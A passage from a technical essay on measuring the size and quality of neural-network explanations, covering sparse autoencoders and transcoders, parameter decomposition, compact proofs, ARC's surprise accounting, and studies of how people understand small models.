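Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question on language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They found that error varied predictably with both dictionary size and the number of active features. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

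Reconstruction error doesn't show how much the remaining mistakes affect the model's predictions. The OpenAI team therefore put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-4 and measured how well it predicted text. They expressed the result as the share of GPT-4's training compute that would have produced an equally good model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as 10% for replacing the activations of a single layer.

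Expressing an increase in loss as an equivalent cut in training compute makes small increases look large, because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. In a 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, an increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to training with 18% less compute. An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 was equivalent to training with 88% less.

### Replacing every MLP layer

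Replacing every layer is a harder test than replacing one, because errors in each replaced layer feed into the next. At Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues did this with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature needs separate decoder weights for every layer it writes to, so a cross-layer transcoder has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as ordinary transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers.

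| Model | Features in the largest dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The copy of the 18-layer model with every MLP layer replaced chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Copies with smaller dictionaries matched the original less often. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The copy also kept the original attention layers, so even 10 million features replaced only part of the model.

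Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt and add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder missed. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but we can't judge the quality of the features from this match, because the error terms would make up for even a very poor transcoder.

A more useful measure is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt rather than to an error term. On one example prompt, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. On a request for malware that contained scrambled words, almost everything active on those words was an error term, so the method couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

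The resulting graph of features can still have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. The table shows the trade-off between size and completeness for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

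An explanation of one prediction can therefore be a graph of 55 nodes, even though the nodes come from a dictionary with millions of features. Another prompt would need a different graph.

### Larger copies and the model's own steps

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change inside the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer. With larger dictionaries, the directions of the effects matched slightly less well, and the errors in their strength got worse.

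The pressure to use few features may be partly responsible. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a toy model whose circuit was known. Suppose that feature A activates feature B in the next layer, and B activates feature C in the layer after that. A single cross-layer feature for A can write all three outputs. The copy then gives the same answer with one active feature instead of three, but it omits the steps through B and C. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges a similar case, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in a chain across layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features, which hid the chain.

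The results of experiments on a model can also depend heavily on the choice of transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested whether changing a feature could redirect a model to a different word in a poem, and found that the size of the effect varied with the transcoder rather than the language model. With one group of transcoders, the change made the new word 100,000 to 10 million times as likely, raising its probability to between 0.48 and 0.85. With another group, the word became only 4 to 157 times as likely, and its probability never exceeded 1 in 200,000.

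A replacement smaller than a transcoder can match the model's predictions more closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept the most active neurons in each MLP layer, set the rest to zero, and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. On Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the 768-wide example, the correction would add about 590,000 weights to the layer's 4.7 million, and the total would still be far below the transcoder's 25 million.

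Transcoders were better at representing specific things, such as a particular pair of words. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature for each of 1,500 pairs, the transcoder's feature responded most strongly to the right pair in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. A larger dictionary may therefore be worth its size to someone who needs such fine distinctions, even if it barely improves the fidelity of the predictions.

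### Why there is no single correct size

As a dictionary grows, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", then looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Features in larger dictionaries tended to be even more specific. Researchers often deal with this by grouping related features by hand, so the number of units in the final explanation also depends on their judgement.

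Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked which features had a close match in a second training run.

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Their share of all activity |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

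The dictionary grew about 32-fold, but the number of repeatable features only slightly more than doubled. Many of these repeatable features corresponded to single neurons in the original layer. We would expect far more of the added features to recur across runs if larger dictionaries were completing one fixed list of the model's features. Features that don't recur can still be meaningful, but a different run would divide up the same activity differently.

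### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Counting only active features always favours splitting. For example, suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, and both are present 1% of the time, as expected if they're independent. A dictionary with just A and B averages 0.20 active features. If we add a third feature for "A and B together" and use the original two only when they occur alone, the average falls to 0.19.

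Ayonrinde and colleagues instead count the bits needed to say which features are present. A feature that is present with probability p takes, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The two-feature dictionary takes 2 × H(0.10) = 0.94 bits, and the split one takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.95, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If A and B occur together 8% of the time, the split dictionary takes only 0.69 bits and becomes the better choice. Splitting pays when the combination is common enough to deserve its own name.

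They also used description length to choose among autoencoders for handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments and dots. Very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

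This is a sensible way to choose a dictionary, and it avoids rewarding sparsity without limit. However, the best size depends on the dataset, the tolerated error and the precision of the values. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) likewise look for the least complex explanation that reaches a required level of faithfulness, but they note that complexity also depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities.

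### Dividing up the weights instead

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and splits its weights into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements based on description length. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks. But every part was as large as the whole network, so storing a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory of the original.

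*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the storage needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern and produces another, so it can be stored as two lists of numbers. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The method also trains a function to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces so that the network's output stays the same. Pieces with an importance of 0 must therefore be removable in any combination.

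This is stricter than removing all the unused pieces at once. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both would not.

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. They used it on their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, leaving out only the weights that convert tokens to and from activations. Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were in use, and a typical position in the text needed 205.

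The full decomposition is about as large as the network. The pieces in use hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger matrices, compared with about 28 million in the weights they describe. As with a transcoder, the replacement is much smaller for each individual input, where 205 pieces hold about 1% to 3% as many numbers as those weights.

These pieces do not seem to split as more become available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, and between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time (counted with a different threshold from the 9,972). Sparsity and fidelity also changed little. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The removal rule probably explains the difference. If the method split a mechanism into many narrow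 pieces and marked only one as important, partly restoring the others would distort the output. The steady count is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can have a natural size, though it comes from small models.

Fidelity remains limited. With only the pieces marked as important for each input, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which corresponds to training with 12% of the original compute. This compares well with the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models differ too much for a close comparison. The decomposition predicted text better than transcoders with a similar number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it was not consistently better when they shared an objective.

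The size of an explanation also depends on the choice of removals. For predicting the closing bracket after "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 pieces that worked when they removed everything else in the expected way, but failed completely when they chose the removals to cause the most damage. A graph that had to withstand such removals needed 162 pieces for a similar but simpler prediction, the closing bracket after "< u". Even the full decomposition broke down under a long enough search for harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to require, since almost every piece could count as important under a strict enough test.

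They also caution that minimizing the number of weights used on an input is only a proxy for finding the shortest description of the computation. One piece can contain as many numbers as another but interact with the network's units in a more complicated way, and there is no general measure of that difference yet.

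## Can an explanation be scored by its length?

The sizes in the previous sections are mostly those of copies or parts of a network. We can also measure the length of an argument for why a network behaves as it does. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to show that it is accurate without trying every input, and the better we understand it, the shorter that argument should be.

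### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

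All 151 models work in much the same way. The attention head takes a weighted average over the four numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is five more than the next largest, it gets about 480 times as much weight. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest one normally gets the highest score.

Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy, which guarantee that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never returns a number above the true accuracy, so running it on one network's weights gives a lower bound for that network. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured the proof's length by counting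 the calculation's arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 20, 50, 30, 10. If the network is right on every input made up of the largest number (50), the last number (10) and just one of the other two, it must also be right on this one. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst-case order for each.

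Shorter, "sub-cubic" proofs check pairs of numbers instead of every combination of three, and use the worst case for whatever each pair leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 100 versions, which brought the total to 102 proof strategies. The table shows averages for some of these strategies across the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
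| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with a cheaper check of the attention weights | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The first sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof but loses another 25 percentage points.

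The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which is far beyond any computer. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### How much does a proof leave unexplained?

The last column of the table measures understanding by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to know what the network does, after accepting the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of the 64 possible outputs on each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof treats the network as a combination of five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4. That makes 12,800 numbers, or roughly 2^14.

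Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that short proofs require understanding. But the link is partly automatic, because a proof has to check the unexplained dimensions by brute force, and each check adds operations that make the proof longer.

Comparing proofs of the same length gives better evidence. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for all the attention weights. The guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted this assumption better. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. So a more faithful explanation did give a better proof, although faithfulness was far from the only influence.

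Across all 102 strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding give weaker guarantees, because they also simplify the network more and any imperfect simplification loses something. A proof's length and guarantee therefore have to be judged together, like a surrogate's size and fidelity.

### Why worst cases add up

A proof must cover every case that hasn't been ruled out. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the same input number. For some numbers, the first part adds 10 to the right answer's score and the second adds nothing. For the others, the second adds 10 and the first adds nothing. The total is always 10, but a proof that works out the worst case for each part separately and adds them gets 0 + 0 = 0, so it can't guarantee the right answer.

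One remedy is to take the second part's average contribution for each input number and add it to the first part before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee from the main sub-cubic proof falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

The problem gets worse as errors pass through several steps. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices, and the main pattern in the result is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the leftover error is small. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

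Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they cancel. If so, a long proof doesn't always mean poor understanding. Someone might know everything worth knowing about a network and still be unable to prove that the remaining noise is harmless.

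*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the method to a network that has an MLP layer and adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. The paper interprets the layer's units as sample points for estimating an integral. This gives a meaningful bound on the layer's output for every input, and computing it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. An MLP is a harder kind of layer, but the network is still tiny.

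### Scoring an explanation by surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes replacing them with heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are 0, but a tenth is the sensible estimate because nobody has found a pattern that suggests otherwise. Unlike a proof, the estimate could be revised if someone found one.

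ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

A heuristic explanation can't be scored by the strength of its guarantee, because it has none. ARC instead asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is, in bits:

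total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. If a pattern had a 1 in 8 chance of arising at random, relying on it adds 3 bits. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour remains after we take those patterns into account. The formula closely resembles the two-part code of minimum description length. Its practical advantage over compact proofs is that both terms are in bits, so we can add them, whereas compact proofs are measured in operations and percentage points, which have no common unit.

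### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine these inputs through seven gates, and a final gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
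|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row amount to 256 bits of surprise.

The first clue, that the final gate is an OR, takes 1 bit to state because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. Each TRUE output then carries 0.415 bits (log₂(1/0.75)), and all 256 together carry 106.25 bits.

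The second clue is in the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so this pattern adds 15 bits. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, but this raises the chance of a TRUE output only to 78.1%, and the total hardly changes.

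The last clue is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs. De Morgan's laws now imply that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One of these laws is that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

A decision tree with a single leaf copies this circuit exactly, so its surrogate size is as small as possible. The 23 bits instead measure how much has to be true of the gates for the circuit to compute such a simple function.

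The most complete explanation doesn't always have the lowest total. For a circuit of the same kind with only four inputs, the full explanation would take 11 bits, while noting just the final OR gate would bring the total to 7.6. Sixteen TRUEs in a row from an OR gate are not surprising enough to justify describing the rest of the circuit. The full explanation gives a lower total only when there is more behaviour to explain.

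### When is a network fully understood?

ARC can be almost certain that the circuit has no better explanation, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding a negated copy. Nobody has this information about a trained network. ARC therefore suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits. If the total surprise is as low as the number of bits, ARC counts the network as fully understood.

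ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this test to tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC focused most on the ones that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and two hidden units. It reads just two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on the sign of a score that is linear within each of several regions. ARC's explanation has three parts:

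- The signs of the parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, determine the layout of the regions. This takes 14 bits.
- In four of the regions, it matters only which of two coefficients is larger. This takes 4 bits.
- In two other regions, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. This takes 11 bits for each region, or 22 in all.

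These add up to 40 bits. The explanation also predicts the error rate almost exactly, so it leaves almost no further surprise. It also shows how to build a network that is always right, by setting each parameter to 1 or −1 and keeping its sign.

ARC considers this network fully understood, but the comparison is loose because nobody measured how many bits of optimization training applied. The upper limit is 320 bits, the space needed to store the ten parameters at ordinary precision. ARC thinks 40 is plausible because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. That guess is reasonable, but a strict test would need an independent estimate.

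The same method would fail on larger networks, because it goes through the linear regions one by one and their number can grow exponentially with depth. The explanation would soon take more bits than the weights. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the explanation of a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network.

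### The network with 432 parameters

The next network ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others take the largest number with a different one left out and subtract the latest. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

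ARC extended this idea by hand-building a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums. It is 99% accurate and easy to understand, but it has 22 hidden units, while the network that inspired it has 16. Both networks have the same design, so that means 726 parameters instead of 432.

The hand-built network would also look like a good surrogate, because the two networks' accuracies imply that they agree on at least 94% of inputs. Yet ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The other 11 units have many connections, and the approximations in the analysis add up to errors that ARC has not dealt with. By its own standard, ARC does not fully understand the trained network.

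That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a large language model completely, although it concerns a demanding kind of explanation. ARC had a good idea of how the task could be done but could not use it to estimate accurately how often the network succeeds.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly used a more practical standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) counts an explanation as good if it lets a computer estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

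Understanding can help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, all hold. Random sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to find one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

An explanation's length is now limited rather than scored. The explanation can be longer than the network by at most a constant factor, and ARC expects it may be just as incomprehensible to people.

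A limit on length doesn't rule out empty explanations, because an explanation could just state the answer, such as "the average output is 0.37". To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts. Once the explanation is fixed, ARC chooses the first part at random, and the task is to estimate the average output over the values of the second. If the first part has 100 bits, there are 2^100 questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

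Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reached this standard for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method calculates how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running any particular input. For example, if the total input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives an average output of 0.399. Random sampling would need about 21,000 inputs to get within roughly 1% of this.

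For a whole network, the method tracks the averages at each layer, how pairs of units vary together, and sometimes the relationships among three or four units. In networks with 256 units per layer, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

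It was especially good at estimating rare events. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, it had a typical error under 30% while using about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs would usually have missed these events.

Random networks have no learned structure to explain, so this is only a first step. Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as an open problem in May 2026. ARC has set a public challenge to match the performance of random sampling on the 432-parameter network, and says that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough.

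### Counting the cost of interpretation

ARC's new standard leaves the human reader out. Gauderis and colleagues try to include one. Their compositional description length has three terms:

total length = wiring + parts + interpretation

The first two terms are the bits needed to describe how the parts of a network connect and what each part computes. The third is the bits needed to relate those parts to concepts that a person already has. This total is provably at least as large as the shortest description of the explanation, so reducing the total also lowers the upper limit on how long the explanation needs to be.

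Gauderis and colleagues minimise complexity subject to a required level of faithfulness, whereas ARC adds the two together. In ordinary statistics, the data are noisy, so a model should not fit them exactly. A network's weights contain no such noise, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer to let the user decide how much error is acceptable. They also apply the requirement to each part of the network separately. A reader must be able to use each part's explanation to reconstruct what that part does within the chosen tolerance, so a description with the right outputs but the wrong steps would not qualify.

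The third term can reverse a decision based on the first two. Suppose we replace a 1,000-bit block with two 300-bit parts and 50 bits of wiring, which shortens the description by 350 bits. If the original block took 100 bits to interpret and the new parts take 200, the explanation is still shorter overall. If the new parts take 500, it is longer.

This states the problem clearly but doesn't yet solve it, because nobody can measure the third term. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. That condition assumes most of what we want to know. They report no experiments showing that any particular code satisfies it, though they cite sparse circuits and similar methods as signs that compression often gives readable results.

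### Other things that make an explanation good

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they collect from the philosophy of science. Other virtues include accuracy, unification (connecting many observations at once), the use of general laws, and fruitfulness (predicting things nobody had observed when the explanation was written).

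Two teams studied the same network and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, though both appeared valid. Researchers had to choose between them, and counting the words in each explanation would not have settled which was right.

Simplicity can mean parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its length in bits) or Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, the previous section's dictionary with one feature per passage is the most parsimonious on any one input but not the most concise.

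Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Here accuracy means the probability that E gives to the observed data. Apart from the sign, this is another two-part code, so an explanation is hard to vary when small changes can't shorten it. Fruitfulness depends less on length. The bracket circuit was fruitful because it correctly predicted some of the full model's mistakes.

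An explanation needs to be more than accurate. A full record of every calculation in a network completely and correctly describes how the network reached its output, but it compresses nothing and can't be used to predict anything new. Being short isn't enough either, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is short but no easier to understand than the original file.

Compact proofs do well by these criteria because they reward both accuracy and brevity and usually require a real mechanism. But the ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and they note that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

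### Does the score depend on the reader's language?

The length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. "Parity" is one word to a reader who knows the term, but a reader who doesn't needs a sentence or two. Translating between programming languages adds up to a constant number of bits, which can easily exceed the 23 or 40 bits in ARC's examples.

Large differences in length can remain after a change of language, such as a switch to another proof system. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a proof depends on the proof system, and they allow only systems in which checking time is proportional to length. If switching systems made some proofs ten times as long, the cubic proof would still be far shorter than the brute-force proof. But most of the sub-cubic proofs take 2^21 or 2^22 operations, so their ranking by length could easily change.

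Total surprise depends less on vocabulary. Inventing a word for "joined to its own negated copy" would not make such a circuit any more likely to arise by chance. The score depends on what we expect a random circuit to look like. ARC assumes that AND and OR gates are equally common. If nine gates in ten were ANDs, two gates would differ only 18% of the time, and the final gate would be an OR only 10% of the time. The total surprise of the same explanation would then be about 36 bits instead of 23.

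An explanation's length also depends on what the reader already knows. ARC adds no length for De Morgan's laws, because they hold for every circuit, but someone who had to learn them first would need a much longer explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this dependence explicit by defining conciseness relative to a background theory, and Gauderis and colleagues do so by giving interpretation its own term. Neither gives a number for any actual group of readers.

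ARC's comparison with sampling avoids this difficulty because a computer reads the explanation, and anyone can measure the error and the number of operations. But an explanation could get an excellent score even if no one could follow it.

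## Do people understand smaller models better?

People usually answer questions about a model faster when it is small. Experiments give much less evidence that a smaller model helps them notice its mistakes or judge when to rely on it. Most of these studies tested only whether people can simulate a model, which means working out its output by hand.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared three ways of writing down a classifier. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. They were less accurate, slower and less confident with larger models, though the link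 with size was weaker in parts of the study.

The format therefore mattered as well as the size. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, add that the study doesn't report whether the students knew anything about the subject, so some of the difficulty might have come from not knowing it.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues studied only trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They asked 69 people, some of them data-mining experts, to answer 98 questions, and recorded their speed, their accuracy and how difficult they found each question. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each test. The most important influence was the "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf someone must reach to answer the question.

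Question depth can vary a lot within one tree. In the five-leaf tree from the opening section, classifying an input with x₁ = 0 takes one test, while classifying the all-ones input takes four. The number of leaves doesn't capture this difference. Piltaver and colleagues proposed instead measuring trees by a weighted sum of their leaves' depths. If each leaf's weight is the share of inputs that reach it, this sum is the average path length, so the result gives some support to the measure that tree regularization uses.

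### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

A common argument for short explanations is that working memory holds only about seven items, as the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956. One item can be a "chunk" that stands for several things, as a familiar abbreviation stands for several words. This suggests that an explanation should be easier to use if it names recurring combinations of conditions.

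In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this along with the effects of length and repetition. Their explanations were sets of rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be to choose dairy or vegetables when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that a learning program produces.

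Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly, and each range covers the meal and medicine versions.

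| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 | In one version |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6–2.4 | In one version |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 | In both |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out where they apply | 7.9–13 | In both |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9–1.9 | In neither |

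Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. Counting lines would miss most of this difference.

Defining a recurring combination once and then referring to it by name shortens a description, but it slowed readers down. This is a problem for using description length to measure how easily people understand a model. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Every question also involved a new alien, so participants had little chance to get used to the names. Someone who worked with the same concepts every day might well find the names helpful.

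None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on the group's experiments, also found large effects on time and little on accuracy. Participants knew to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. They also rated longer explanations and those with more concepts as harder to use. But working faster earned them a higher rate of pay, so they had a reason to dislike explanations that slowed them down.

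The type of question often mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the experiment on length, deciding whether a changed fact would change the answer took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and people got it wrong more often.

### Predicting, following and correcting a model

In these experiments the rules were right by definition, so participants never had to judge whether the model was wrong about the world. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also studied that judgment. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

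The model was a linear formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

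For each apartment in the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, which is clear evidence that a small, visible model is easier to simulate.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model's predictions more closely in their final estimates than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. People would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions.

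The third experiment measured reliance in another way. Participants estimated every price before learning about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

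In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in their model than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could catch the formula's mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

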